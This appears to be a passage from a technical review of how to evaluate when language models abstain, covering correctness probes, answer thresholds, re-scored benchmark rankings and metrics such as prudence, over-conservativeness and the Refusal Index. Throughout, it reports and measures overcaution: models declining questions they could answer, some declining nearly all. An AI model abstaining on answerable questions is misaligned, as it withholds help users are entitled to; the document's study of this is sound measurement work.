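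A probe may succeed without having found the model's knowledge of itself. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) points out that hidden states also contain information about the question, such as its subject and format, which may be enough to predict many failures. Ashuach and colleagues tested this by predicting one model's successes from another model's hidden states. Over all questions, the other model's states usually worked about as well as the model's own. On factual questions where the two models differed in success, the model's own states had a small advantage, at most 0.034 in AUROC when averaged over layers. In maths they had no reliable advantage.

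*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) trains one predictor on the past results of many models. It reports that, on models absent from the training data, this predictor outperformed without retraining the predictors built specifically for those models. This could help an evaluator who has few results from the model under test. But the predictor must rely largely on patterns that models share, so it is likely to be weakest on questions that this model can answer and others can't, or the reverse.

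A model's success is harder to predict when it reasons more. When Lugoloobi and colleagues raised GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning from low to high, its success rate on maths rose from 86.6% to 92.0%, but the AUROC of a linear probe predicting that success fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The probe reads the hidden states before the reasoning starts, so its prediction may not reflect what the model works out while reasoning. A more complex probe recovered much of the loss, reaching 0.76. For models that reason at length, predictions made from the question alone need retesting at the reasoning setting users will get.

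### Circularity in predictors built on internal states

A predictor that reads a model's hidden states may measure the model's confidence rather than its ability. If that confidence also drives abstention, the evaluator is checking the model's self-assessment against itself.

Suppose a model can answer 100 of 200 questions. It is confident on 70 of those 100 and on 20 of the questions it can't answer, and it abstains whenever it isn't confident. A predictor of ability that tracks this confidence perfectly will label the 90 answered questions as within the model's ability and the 110 declined ones as beyond it. Judged by these labels, the model will appear to have made no mistakes, although it abstained unnecessarily on 30 questions and answered 20 on which it should have abstained. The predictor will still seem reasonably accurate, because it classifies 75% of the questions correctly.

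Results from Cencerrado and colleagues are direct evidence that probes pick up abstention. Some of the models they tested replied "I don't know" even though the prompt urged them to answer. The questions that got this reply lay further towards the "incorrect" end of the direction than questions the models had tried and got wrong. The researchers concluded that the direction also captures confidence. But they had labelled these abstentions as incorrect answers in the training data. This adds a second source of circularity, because the predictor is trained to treat questions the model declines as questions it can't answer.

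Even with abstentions removed from the labels, a probe may track the model's own judgement of an answer rather than its correctness. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested probes on cases where the two disagree. Lu sampled eight answers to each question from four open models, kept one right and one wrong answer where possible, and asked the model whether each was correct. This produced right answers that the model confidently rejected and wrong answers that it confidently endorsed. Lu then trained probes using only the answers' correctness as labels. A probe for correctness should rank the right answers higher. But when Lu trained on maths and tested on questions about films, or the reverse, the probes ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones in 57% to 87% of pairs.

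Lu selected cases of strong disagreement, so his results don't show how often this happens in ordinary use. His models had at most 14 billion parameters, and his probes used hidden states from after the answer, whereas a predictor of ability uses those from before it. Still, the experiment shows that a probe trained on correct labels doesn't necessarily measure correctness.

An evaluator can reduce the circularity by training the predictor on forced answers and by using an assessor or another model's hidden states. The evaluator still needs to check the predictor on the declined questions, because good calibration over the whole benchmark can hide errors there. In the example of 200 questions, the predictor classes all 110 declined questions as beyond the model's ability, but the model could answer 27% of them. Forcing answers to a random 50 of those questions would probably yield about 14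 right ones, enough to show that the predictor had missed many unnecessary abstentions.

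## Choosing how likely to be right a model must be before it answers

The evaluator sets the answer threshold by assigning a numerical value to a right answer, a wrong answer, and an abstention.

If a model is right with probability p, answering earns p × correct + (1 − p) × wrong on average, where "correct" and "wrong" stand for the two rewards. Abstaining earns a fixed reward. Answering is therefore better whenever p is greater than

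p* = (abstain − wrong) / (correct − wrong).

C. K. Chow published this rule in 1970 for recognition systems that can reject an input, and Ravikumar applies it to language model benchmarks. The table shows the calculation for a question with an expected accuracy of 0.6.

| Correct | Wrong | Abstain | p* | Average reward for answering | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| +3 | −1 | 0 | 0.25 | +1.4 | Answer |
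| +1 | −4 | 0 | 0.8 | −1.0 | Abstain |
| +1 | −4 | −2 | 0.4 | −1.0 | Answer |
| +1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.6 | Answer |

With rewards of +3 and −1, the question belongs in the within-ability group, and abstaining on it is unnecessary. With +1 and −4, it belongs in the beyond-ability group, and abstaining is appropriate. The third row has the same penalty for errors but also penalizes abstaining, perhaps because the user must then pay an expert. Answering still loses one point on average, but abstaining loses two, so answering is better. The last row is ordinary accuracy scoring, under which a model should answer however unlikely it is to be right.

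If abstaining scores zero, an evaluator can set the threshold by deciding how many right answers would make up for one wrong answer. If that number is n, the threshold is p* = n/(n + 1), which is 0.8 when n is 4 and 0.9 when n is 9.

The rule also shows how serious a mistaken decision is. Answering instead of abstaining changes the average reward by (correct − wrong) × (p − p*). With rewards of +1 for a correct answer and −4 for a wrong one, a model that should have abstained loses 0.1 points on average if it answers a question with an expected accuracy of 0.78, and 2.5 points if the expected accuracy is 0.3.

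Multiplying all three rewards by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to each, leaves p* unchanged, so researchers write the same threshold in several ways. For a threshold of 0.8, some give one point for a right answer, zero for abstaining and minus four for a wrong answer. Others give one point for a right answer, 0.8 for abstaining and zero for a wrong answer. A model should make the same decisions under both schemes, but the scores are on different scales, so an evaluator can't compare them directly.

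### How the threshold changes a ranking

Ravikumar re-scored eight models' published 2024 results on SimpleQA. He gave one point for a right answer and none for abstaining. For a wrong answer, he subtracted either one point, which sets the threshold at 0.5, or two, which sets it at about 0.67. The table lists the models in order of accuracy, with their new ranks in brackets. The middle column, calculated from his figures, is the share of attempted questions that each model got right.

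| Model | Correct (%) | Wrong (%) | Right when it answered (%) | Score at p* = 0.5 | Score at p* ≈ 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 42.7 | 48.1 | 47.0 | −5.4 (1) | −53.5 (5) |
| GPT-4o | 38.2 | 60.8 | 38.6 | −22.6 (6) | −83.4 (6) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 28.9 | 36.1 | 44.5 | −7.2 (2) | −43.3 (3) |
| Claude 3 Opus | 23.5 | 36.9 | 38.9 | −13.4 (3) | −50.3 (4) |
| GPT-4o mini | 8.6 | 90.5 | 8.7 | −81.9 (8) | −172.4 (8) |
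| o1-mini | 8.1 | 63.4 | 11.3 | −55.3 (7) | −118.7 (7) |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 5.7 | 19.3 | 22.8 | −13.6 (4) | −32.9 (1) |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 5.1 | 19.6 | 20.6 | −14.5 (5) | −34.1 (2) |
| Always abstaining | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

GPT-4o ranks second on accuracy but sixth at a threshold of 0.5, behind Claude 3 Haiku, which got only about one question in 20 right. Haiku ranks higher because it attempted only a quarter of the questions and so made far fewer errors. At the higher threshold, the two models that abstained most take the top two places.

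Always abstaining scores zero, which beats all eight models at both thresholds. A model scores above zero only if the share of its answers that are right exceeds p*, and the best share here is o1-preview's 47.0%. A system that never answers is useless, so this result means only that users who weigh errors this heavily would be worse off relying on any of the eight models for questions like these. The models could have scored above zero without knowing more, by withholding more of their wrong answers. GPT-4o would have scored about +8 at a threshold of 0.5 if it had kept its right answers and withheld about half of its wrong ones.

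Ravikumar recommends publishing scores across the whole range of thresholds, because results can differ a lot between them. Any set of rewards in which a right answer is worth more than silence, and silence at least as much as a wrong answer, reduces to a single threshold, p*. Scores for every p* from 0 to 1 therefore cover all such rewards, and readers can look up the threshold that fits their own use. In his results, GPT-4o ranks second until a threshold of about 0.27, where Claude 3.5 Sonnet overtakes it, and GPT-4o is sixth from about 0.45. It scores better than always abstaining up to a threshold of 0.386. GPT-4o could be a reasonable choice for a quiz game with a threshold of 0.25, but none of these models is suitable for a use that needs 0.8.

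The sweep uses fixed replies, so it can't show how the models would have responded if they had been told the penalty. Ravikumar notes that plotting how accuracy changes as a model answers fewer questions would require the model's confidence on each question.

AA-Omniscience, an index of factual reliability that Jackson and colleagues introduced in 2025, penalizes wrong answers in a public ranking of models. According to Ravikumar, it deducts as much for a wrong answer as it gives for a right one, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5. Ravikumar also reports that only three of the 36 models in the original results scored above zero, meaning that they gave more right answers than wrong ones. But a single score doesn't separate knowledge from good abstention. On 100 questions, a model with 60 right answers and 40 wrong ones scores 20, and so does one with 30 right, 10 wrong and 60 abstentions.

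### Stating the threshold in the question

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that benchmarks should tell the model the threshold. The researchers examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine graded answers as right or wrong, with no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, used a ten-point scale on which saying "I don't know" might score lower than a fair answer containing false claims. The researchers think that adding more tests of hallucination won't help much while the main benchmarks keep rewarding guesses.

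"Why Language Models Hallucinate" proposes adding an instruction to each question that tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident. The instruction also states the scoring, in which a right answer earns one point, "I don't know" earns zero, and a mistake loses t/(1 − t) points. The penalty is 1 for a threshold of 0.5 and 9 for 0.9. The paper prints a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but its formula gives 3, so an evaluator who copied the 2 would be setting a threshold of about 0.67.

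Some exams, including earlier versions of the American SAT, have penalised wrong answers and told candidates so in the instructions. The researchers concede that the ideal penalty would reflect the real harm of an error, but this harm varies too much between uses and users for a general benchmark, so they prefer to state a threshold openly even if it is somewhat arbitrary. A single model could do best under every penalty by adjusting to the stated threshold, whereas with an unstated threshold, a model that abstains often does best under some penalties and one that rarely abstains does best under others. The researchers also want to add thresholds to established benchmarks such as SWE-bench, a set of programming tasks, because developers compete on those scores.

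The same four researchers returned to the argument in *Nature* in May 2026, with *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* summarises their case study of four frontier models, which abstained more as the stated threshold rose. But at thresholds of 0.75 and 0.9, all four still scored worse than they would have by always abstaining.

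### Whether models respond to the stated penalty

In *Good Memory Has ECC*, Berman and Deng (2026) tested models that process both text and images, using the +3/−1 and +1/−4 schemes worked out above. They showed each model a long stream of numbers or a video, then asked whether a short sequence or an event had appeared in it. The prompt stated the rewards and told the model to answer only if its confidence was above the threshold they imply, which is 25% for the first scheme and 80% for the second.

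Coverage barely changed between the two schemes. The largest fall was from 67.0% to 60.8%, for Qwen2.5-VL on real videos about a minute long. Some models answered more often when errors were penalized more heavily. Qwen3-Omni's coverage on streams of numbers rose from 39.3% to 47.4%.

Whether unchanged coverage is a serious mistake depends on how accurate the model is. InternVL3.5 38B answered every question about the minute-long videos under both schemes and was right on 91.5%, so answering everything was worthwhile even at the strict threshold. The 30B version also answered every question about short artificial videos, but was right on only 48.6%. With +1 for a right answer and −4 for a wrong one, it lost an average of 1.57 points per question.

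The opposite error occurred under the lenient scheme. The answer was "yes" for about half of the questions about number streams and "no" for the rest, so even a blind guess would score about one point on average. No model should have abstained, yet Qwen3-Omni left about six in ten of those questions unanswered. Some of these may not have been decisions to abstain, because Berman and Deng also counted replies as unanswered if they ran out of space or used the wrong format.

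*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* separates the threshold's effect on abstention from that of the prompt's wording. Its 12 main models are three training stages each of OLMo 3, OLMo 2, Tulu 3 and SmolLM3, all open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Each prompt included a threshold, the reward for abstaining, and an instruction to abstain if the model's probability of being right was below the threshold. Some prompts had an extra line that limited replies to an answer or "I abstain". The table gives average abstention rates on 500 questions from TriviaQA and PopQA.

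| Prompt | No threshold | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the "I abstain" line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the "I abstain" line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

The line raised abstention from 4% to 54% even when the prompt set no threshold, so the 91% alone does not show that the models became careful because errors were heavily penalized. With the line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 changed abstention by less than one percentage point. Without it, the same increase lowered abstention by 5.5 points, although a higher threshold should never make a model answer more.

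Eight other open models, with 7 to 32 billion parameters, responded about as little to the threshold when the line was present. The study didn't test frontier models, and those in the *Nature* case study did abstain more at higher thresholds. The study is therefore good evidence that a model can abstain often without following the threshold, but weak evidence about how the strongest current models behave.

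### Misjudging ability or ignoring the threshold

Suppose a model has an expected accuracy of 60% on a question and the stated threshold is 80%. If it answers, that is a missed abstention, whatever the reason. If the model's confidence was 90%, it applied the threshold correctly but was overconfident. If its confidence was 60%, that confidence was accurate, but the model did not apply the threshold. The difference matters to a developer because better calibration would fix only the overconfidence.

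A low score doesn't show whether a model overestimated how likely it was to be right, didn't follow the threshold, or both. Without the "I abstain" line, all 12 models in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* scored worse than always abstaining at a threshold of 0.75. They were right on only 35% to 61% of the questions when they had to answer, so either problem, or both, could explain their scores.

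One way to check whether a model follows the threshold is to ask it the same question at several thresholds. A model that declines at 0.5 shouldn't answer at 0.9, however badly it judges its ability, unless changing the threshold also changes its confidence. On average, the 12 models made at least one such reversal on 13.5% of the questions, and the worst did so on 40.1%. The check needs no measure of confidence, but passing it doesn't prove that a model follows the threshold, because a model that abstains on everything also passes.

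That limitation affects the results with the "I abstain" line, where reversals were much rarer. The final version of OLMo 3 declined 483 of 500 questions at a threshold of 0.5. If it put its chance of being right below 50% on each one, it was following the threshold. When it had to answer them, it got 32% right, so many of the abstentions were probably appropriate. But abstaining on nearly everything withholds answers that the model could give reliably.

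A more direct test is to tell the model how likely its answer is to be right, so it doesn't have to estimate this itself. The study showed each model one of its own answers, stated the probability that the answer was correct, and asked whether to give it or abstain. A model told that an answer has a 70% chance of being right should give it at a threshold of 0.5 and withhold it at 0.9. On a scale where 0 means the threshold makes no difference and 1 means the model follows it exactly, the 12 models averaged 0.037. A model whose decisions changed gradually around the right threshold would score about 0.22, so gradual changes alone don't explain the low average.

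The evidence is clearest for OLMo 3, which relied mainly on the probability it was given. Tulu 3 and SmolLM3 gave about as much weight to their own assessment of the answer as to the given probability, so the test doesn't fully show whether they misjudge their answers or ignore the threshold. Models may also be able to apply a threshold but not do so in practice. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 and Phi-4 0.31 on this test, although on only 20 questions. But with the "I abstain" line, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention on ordinary questions by only about three percentage points.

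An evaluator with a specific use in mind should use the threshold for that use to sort the questions into those the model should answer and those it shouldn't, and test the model with the prompt its users will have. If that prompt doesn't specify how much worse a wrong answer is than an abstention, the model lacks the information to apply the right threshold. The evaluator can still count the errors that matter for the intended use, but shouldn't treat them as a failure to follow instructions.

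### Training a model to follow the threshold, or applying it from outside

A developer can try to train a model to follow the threshold, or let the model answer every question and have a separate program decide which answers to show. In *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026) compared the two approaches on Qwen3-14B. A right answer earned 1 − t points, a wrong one lost t, and abstaining earned nothing, so answering gained points on average only when the chance of being right was above the threshold t.

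They trained four versions of the model by reinforcement learning, in which the model tries several replies and learns to favour those with higher rewards. The training prompts used thresholds of 0.60, 0.75 and 0.90, and the tests used 0.65 and 0.85. For the outside approach, they asked the original model whether its answer was correct and recorded the probability it gave to "True". A filter adjusted this probability to match the model's accuracy on 500 separate questions, then showed only answers whose adjusted probability was above the threshold. They also trained a selector, a copy of the model that learned from 8,000 graded answers to estimate whether an answer was right.

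The table gives results for 2,000 questions from TriviaQA and the score on 500 from NQ-Open, another set of factual questions. Each score is an average over both test thresholds and, for trained methods, over three training runs.

| Method | Answered (%) | Wrong among answers (%) | Score, TriviaQA | Score, NQ-Open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4 | 42.9 | −0.141 | −0.279 |
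| Best reinforcement learning version | 27.6 | 22.1 | +0.009 | −0.023 |
| Filter on the original model's confidence | 20.2 | 23.0 | +0.024 | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9 | 14.5 | +0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always abstaining | 0 | – | 0 | 0 |

On TriviaQA, the selector showed more answers than the filter overall, and a smaller share of them were wrong. It scored higher at both thresholds, with the larger gap at 0.65. At that threshold, both showed about 40% of the answers, but 16.2% of those the selector showed were wrong, compared with 23.0% for the filter. Almost all the additional answers came at 0.85, where the filter showed only two of 2,000 answers, both right, and the selector showed 20.9%, of which 11.3% were wrong.

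Reinforcement learning made the model more cautious but hardly taught it to follow the threshold. Raising the stated threshold from 0.65 to 0.85 lowered coverage on TriviaQA by 2.0 percentage points in the best version and by 2.2 points in a version whose training rewards ignored the threshold. None of the three planned comparisons between training methods showed a clear difference.

Terven and colleagues point out one way the reward can fail to teach the threshold. Suppose the model tries several replies to a question, some right and some wrong, but none that abstain. At a threshold of 0.65, right replies earn 0.35 and wrong ones −0.65. At 0.85, they earn 0.15 and −0.85. In both cases a right reply scores exactly one point more than a wrong one, and the training depends only on such differences. The threshold affects what the model learns only if at least one reply abstains and another doesn't.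 The researchers don't claim that this explains their results.

*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* reports a similar difficulty with another kind of training. A version of OLMo 3 trained on examples with thresholds of 0.5 and 0.9 answered 31% of questions at 0.5 but only 17% at the more lenient 0.3. A version trained on four thresholds answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, with 64% answered at 0.3, 27% at 0.5 and 5% at 0.75. But a short instruction made both versions answer almost everything. At a threshold of 0.75, "Keep your reply to a few words" raised the first version's coverage from 1% to over 90%, and the second's to 93%.

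A model can't ignore a threshold applied from outside, so any remaining errors of judgement come from the confidence estimate. For the 12 main models, the same study used a filter much like that of Terven and colleagues. At a threshold of 0.5, the filter showed answers to 46% of questions, and 71% of those answers were right. At 0.75, it showed 17%, of which 82% were right. At 0.9, it showed 4%, of which 89% were right, slightly below the threshold. But the study had adjusted the confidence estimates using other questions from the same test set. When it made the adjustment on TriviaQA and applied the filter to PopQA at a threshold of 0.75, the result was worse than always abstaining.

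The selector had the same problem on NQ-Open, because Terven and colleagues had trained and adjusted it on TriviaQA. Its confidence was too high for the new questions, and at a threshold of 0.65, only 54.3% of the answers it showed were graded as right. Part of the shortfall came from strict grading, which required an exact match with a reference answer. When the researchers reviewed 150 responses from the two datasets, they found 40 right answers that had been marked wrong. Correcting these grades raised the selector's average score on NQ-Open from −0.012 to −0.004, which is too close to zero to show whether it did better or worse than always abstaining.

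## Scoring abstention inside and outside the model's ability

After sorting the questions into groups, the evaluator counts the abstentions in each group. Totals over the whole benchmark can't replace this count. Suppose two models face the same 1,000 questions, and each gets 450 right, gets 250 wrong and abstains on 300. Both have 70% coverage, are right on 64.3% of the questions they attempt, and score 200 at an answer threshold of 0.5, with one point for a right answer and minus one for a wrong one. In a second pass, model A gets 60 of the 300 declined questions right and model B gets 150.

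| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Within ability: answered | 450 | 450 |
| Within ability: declined | 60 | 150 |
| Beyond ability: answered | 250 | 250 |
| Beyond ability: declined | 240 | 150 |
| Abstention rate within ability | 11.8% | 25.0% |
| Abstention rate beyond ability | 49.0% | 37.5% |
| Difference between the rates | 0.37 | 0.125 |

A question counts here as within a model's ability if the model answers it correctly, whether it answers freely or is forced to. A simple measure of whether the model abstains on the right questions is its abstention rate on questions beyond its ability minus its abstention rate on questions within it. The difference is 1 for a model that abstains on exactly the questions beyond its ability, and 0 for one that always abstains, never abstains or abstains at random. A negative difference means the model abstains more often on questions it can answer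 than on those it can't.

Model B can answer 600 of the questions and A only 510. If both had to answer everything, B would score 200 and A 20. Abstaining adds 180 points to A's score and nothing to B's, because B withholds as many right answers as wrong ones. Both models end up with 200 points because A's better abstention makes up for the smaller number of questions it can answer.

### Comparing a model with itself before training

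Yang, Chern and colleagues (2023), in *Alignment for Honesty*, used rates like these to test whether training had taught a model to abstain. They treated a question as known if the original model had answered it correctly, and then looked at what the trained model did with it. They defined three scores:

- Over-conservativeness is the share of the questions the original model got right on which the trained model abstains.
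- Prudence is the share of the questions that neither model got right on which the trained model abstains. If N(x→y) is the number of questions with reply x before training and y after it, prudence is [N(wrong→abstained) + N(abstained→abstained)] / [N(wrong→abstained) + N(abstained→abstained) + N(wrong→wrong) + N(abstained→wrong)].
- Honesty is ½ × (prudence + 1 − over-conservativeness).

Suppose the original versions of A and B had given the same answers as the two passes above. A's prudence would be 49.0% and its over-conservativeness 11.8%, which gives an honesty score of 68.6%. B's honesty score would be 56.3%. The honesty score is 50% plus half the difference between prudence and over-conservativeness, so a model that always abstains or never abstains gets 50%.

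The researchers sampled ten replies to each of 8,000 TriviaQA questions, then trained Llama-2-13B-chat on the questions. The Absolute method counted a question as known if at least one reply was right, and trained the model to answer known questions correctly and give a fixed "I don't know" to the others. Confidence-Verb added to the answer for each known question a phrase expressing how often the sampled replies had been right. Multisample trained on all ten replies but replaced the wrong ones with "I don't know", so a question with nine right replies supplied nine answers and one abstention. The table gives the results on TriviaQA test questions, in percent.

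| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0 | 0 | 50.0 | 73.7 |
| Prompt that allows abstention | 33.8 | 12.5 | 60.6 | 64.7 |
| Absolute | 47.7 | 9.9 | 68.9 | 71.3 |
| Confidence-Verb | 58.9 | 10.7 | 74.1 | 73.3 |
| Multisample | 67.7 | 15.9 | 75.9 | 68.9 |

Training worked much better than the prompt, and methods that taught the model how often it was right did best. But the honesty score gives equal weight to the questions the original model could answer and those it couldn't, even though it could answer nearly three quarters of them. Out of 1,000 questions, the prompted model abstained on about 92 that the original had got right and at most 89 that it had got wrong. Judged by the original model's answers, at least half of these abstentions were unnecessary, although the prompted model's honesty score was well above 50%.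 Multisample abstained on about 117 questions that the original had got right and at most 178 that it had got wrong.

The gains carried over to other questions, though with more unnecessary abstention. On Non-AmbigQA, a set of unambiguous factual questions, Multisample had the highest honesty score, 70.18, but abstained on 24.37% of the questions the original model had got right. Yang and colleagues also wrote 1,000 questions about scientific papers from 2023 that the model couldn't have seen. Multisample abstained on 86.2% of these, compared with 28.9% for the prompt alone.

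The labels come from the model before training, so they become outdated if training changes what the model can answer. Suppose a model could answer 700 questions correctly before training, can no longer answer 50 of them afterward, and abstains on all 50. Those abstentions are appropriate, but they raise over-conservativeness by 7.1 percentage points. If the model instead abstains on a question that it can answer only after training, the abstention is unnecessary but still raises prudence.

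Neither score reflects a forgotten fact if the model makes up an answer. The researchers tested for forgetting with 1,000 questions that the original model had written and always answered correctly. A version trained to answer every question, including ones it didn't know, got 87.7% of these 1,000 right and gave about 123 false answers, but its over-conservativeness remained zero. The researchers deliberately left forgetting out of both scores to keep it separate from dishonesty, and they recommend reporting accuracy as well.

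Their TriviaQA results suggest that such changes are common. Of every 1,000 questions, Multisample abstained on about 117 that the original model had got right, yet its accuracy fell by only 48. It must therefore have correctly answered at least 69 others that the original model had not, or slightly fewer because a few replies combined "I don't know" with the right answer. Running the second pass on the trained model avoids the problem.

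Scores with the same name can also measure different things. *Phoenix-VL 1.5 Medium Technical Report* (2026) adopts prudence, over-conservativeness and honesty from this framework, but applies them to questions with fixed labels. For example, questions that need live prices, private records or knowledge of the future are labelled "should refuse". Like other fixed-label scores, these don't account for what the model can answer, so they can't be compared with those in *Alignment for Honesty*.

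### Error capture and correct-answer retention

Zong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *I-CALM*, group the questions by the current model's own answers in two passes, as in the two-model example. Error capture is the share of all wrong answers, free or forced, that the model initially withheld. Correct-answer retention is the share of all right answers that it gave without being forced. Their sum minus one is Youden's J, a measure borrowed from medical testing. It equals the abstention rate on questions the model gets wrong minus the rate on questions it gets right. Model A has an error capture of 0.490, a retention of 0.882 and a J of 0.37.

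I-CALM is a prompt meant to improve abstention. It asks the model to state its confidence, announces rewards for each outcome, and lists five principles, such as not making assumptions without evidence. The main version offers +1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and +0.4 for abstaining, so answering has the higher expected reward only when the chance of being right is above 0.7. On PopQA, the paper compares I-CALM with a prompt that only tells the model to say "I don't know" when uncertain, and with a filter that shows the answers with the highest stated confidence, as many as I-CALM gave.

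| Model | Method | Coverage | Error capture | Retention | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | "I don't know" prompt | 0.290 | 0.877 | 0.468 | 0.345 |
| | Confidence filter | 0.564 | 0.660 | 0.822 | 0.482 |
| | I-CALM | 0.564 | 0.636 | 0.808 | 0.444 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | "I don't know" prompt | 0.704 | 0.470 | 0.836 | 0.306 |
| | Confidence filter | 0.706 | 0.476 | 0.852 | 0.328 |
| | I-CALM | 0.706 | 0.501 | 0.879 | 0.380 |
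| Llama 3 8B | "I don't know" prompt | 0.002 | 1.000 | 0.006 | 0.006 |
| | Confidence filter | 0.447 | 0.636 | 0.639 | 0.275 |
| | I-CALM | 0.447 | 0.685 | 0.805 | 0.490 |

With the plain prompt, GPT-5 mini withheld 87.7% of its errors, but it also withheld more than half of its right answers. The figures imply that it could answer about 484 of every 1,000 questions, and that it answered 227 of these correctly and withheld the other 257. It declined 710 questions in all, so 36% of its abstentions were unnecessary. A model that declined 710 questions at random would have an error capture (the share of errors withheld) of about 0.71. Llama 3 8B withheld practically every error by declining 99.8% of the questions, so error capture needs a second number beside it.

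I-CALM had a higher J than the confidence filter for Gemini and Llama but a lower one for GPT-5 mini. Zong and colleagues report an average improvement of 28.7% over the best alternative with the same coverage. Most of that average comes from Llama, a small model from 2024, which improved by 78%, while Gemini improved by 16% and GPT-5 mini fell by 8%. A broader test compared I-CALM with simpler versions of its own prompt. Across five models and three datasets, the full version had the highest J in 14 of 15 cases.

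Removing the announced rewards from the prompt raised GPT-5 mini's coverage from 0.56 to 0.76 and lowered J from 0.44 to 0.33. Removing the request for confidence lowered coverage to 0.25 and J to 0.30. J fell by a similar amount in both cases, although the model answered too freely in the first and abstained too freely in the second. An evaluator needs error capture and retention as well as J to distinguish the two.

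### The Refusal Index

J changes when a model becomes more or less cautious, even if it is no better at recognising which questions it would get wrong. In *Can LLMs Refuse Questions They Do Not Know?*, Pan, Xu and colleagues (2025) proposed the Refusal Index to measure this ability separately from caution. The index is the rank correlation, across questions, between the model's probability of abstaining and its probability of being wrong. It is 1 if the model is always more likely to abstain on questions it is more likely to get wrong, and 0 if there is no such tendency.

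Measuring both probabilities directly would take many samples per question. Pan and colleagues instead estimate the index from the four counts that two passes produce. They use a Gaussian copula, a model of how two quantities vary together that makes no assumption about how each is distributed on its own. For model A, the calculation runs as follows:

1. Find the share of questions the model declines, which is 30%, and the share it gets wrong in either pass, which is 49%.
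2. Assume that each question has two hidden scores, one for the tendency to abstain and one for the tendency to be wrong. After conversion to a common scale, the scores follow a two-variable normal distribution with correlation ρ. The model abstains on the 30% of questions with the highest abstention scores and is wrong on the 49% with the highest error scores.
3. Find the ρ that best reproduces the overlap. If the scores were unrelated, 147 questions would fall into both sets. The actual number is 240, which requires a ρ of about 0.63.
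4. Convert ρ to a rank correlation with the formula (6/π) × arcsin(ρ/2), which gives about 0.61.

Model B's overlap is 150 questions, compared with the 120 expected if the scores were unrelated. Its ρ is about 0.22 and its Refusal Index is about 0.21.

The four counts can't confirm that the copula is the right model, because once the totals are fixed, only one number in the table can vary, and ρ can be chosen to match it. A better test is whether the index stays the same when a model becomes more cautious. Pan and colleagues gave five models four prompts that encouraged abstention to different degrees on SimpleQA. They measured each score's variation as its standard deviation divided by its mean. The abstention rate varied by 39% on average, accuracy among attempted questions by 19%, and SimpleQA's F-score, which combines that accuracy with the share of all questions answered correctly, by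 22%. The Refusal Index varied by only 9% on average, but by 23% for Gemma 3 12B.

The next table uses the copula to calculate what would happen if model A abstained more or less while its knowledge and Refusal Index of 0.61 stayed fixed. The last three columns give A's total score per 1,000 questions at different answer thresholds, with one point for a right answer and zero for abstaining.

| Abstentions | Right answers withheld | Wrong answers withheld | J | Score at p* = 0.2 | Score at p* = 0.5 | Score at p* = 0.8 |
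|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9 | 91 | 0.17 | 401 | 102 | −1,095 |
| 300 | 60 | 240 | 0.37 | 388 | 200 | −550 |
| 500 | 146 | 354 | 0.44 | 330 | 228 | −180 |

J more than doubles as A abstains more, although A recognises its errors equally well in every row. The row with the lowest J has the best score when the penalty for errors is small, because the model should then answer nearly everything. At a threshold of 0.8, even 500 abstentions are too few.

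Pan and colleagues tested 16 models. On SimpleQA, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude 3.5 Haiku had the highest index, 0.52. GPT-4.1 scored 0.28, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite was lowest at 0.12. A model with a high index isn't necessarily useful. Claude 3.5 Haiku declined 93% of the questions and answered only 2% correctly. Differences in accuracy accounted for about 24% of the variation in the index. The researchers found that the model's developer predicted the index better than accuracy did. Claude and most Qwen models scored above what their accuracy predicted, and the GPT-4.1, Gemini and GLM models scored below. That pattern is suggestive at best, because most of these developers had only two or three models in the test.

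*Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026) measured how much information a model's confidence carries about whether its answer is right. Models with more informative confidence gained more accuracy from withholding the half of their answers they were least confident in (rank correlation 0.80). But their accuracy after withholding still depended mainly on how accurate they were before, so a model can be very good at choosing what to withhold and still give worse answers than one that knows more.

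The Refusal Index also agrees well with a measure that requires more computation. Pan and colleagues sampled 100 responses to each question to see how often a model chose to answer, then calculated how well that frequency separated right from wrong answers. Across models, this measure had a correlation of 0.85 with the index.

The Refusal Index ranks models less consistently than simpler measures do. The researchers ranked models in eight settings (the four SimpleQA prompts and four other tests) and measured agreement on a scale where 1 means identical rankings. The index scored 0.47, while five simpler measures, including plain accuracy, scored between 0.69 and 0.90. After the researchers removed the effects of accuracy and abstention rate, the index scored 0.49 and the others 0.30 to 0.39. They conclude that the simpler measures are consistent mostly because accuracy and abstention rates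 are. That is a fair point, but someone choosing between models sees the raw ranking, and a model that leads on one dataset may not lead on the next.

Small differences in the index are also unreliable. GPT-4.1's 95% interval ran from 0.19 to 0.37, a range that includes the scores of seven other models. The paper gives Gemma 3 12B a score of 0.25, which is outside its reported interval of −0.07 to 0.19, so at least one of those figures must be wrong. The index needs about 25% more questions to be as stable as accuracy on attempted questions.

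### Poor discrimination or a badly chosen threshold

Suppose a model can answer 60 of 100 questions but cannot tell which 60, so its confidence is 60% on each. At an answer threshold of 0.5, it should answer them all. Doing so scores 20, while declining a random half would score 10 on average and declining all of them would score zero. But answering them all counts as 40 missed abstentions, and J is zero. At a threshold of 0.8, the model should decline every question, which counts as 60 unnecessary abstentions, and J is again zero.

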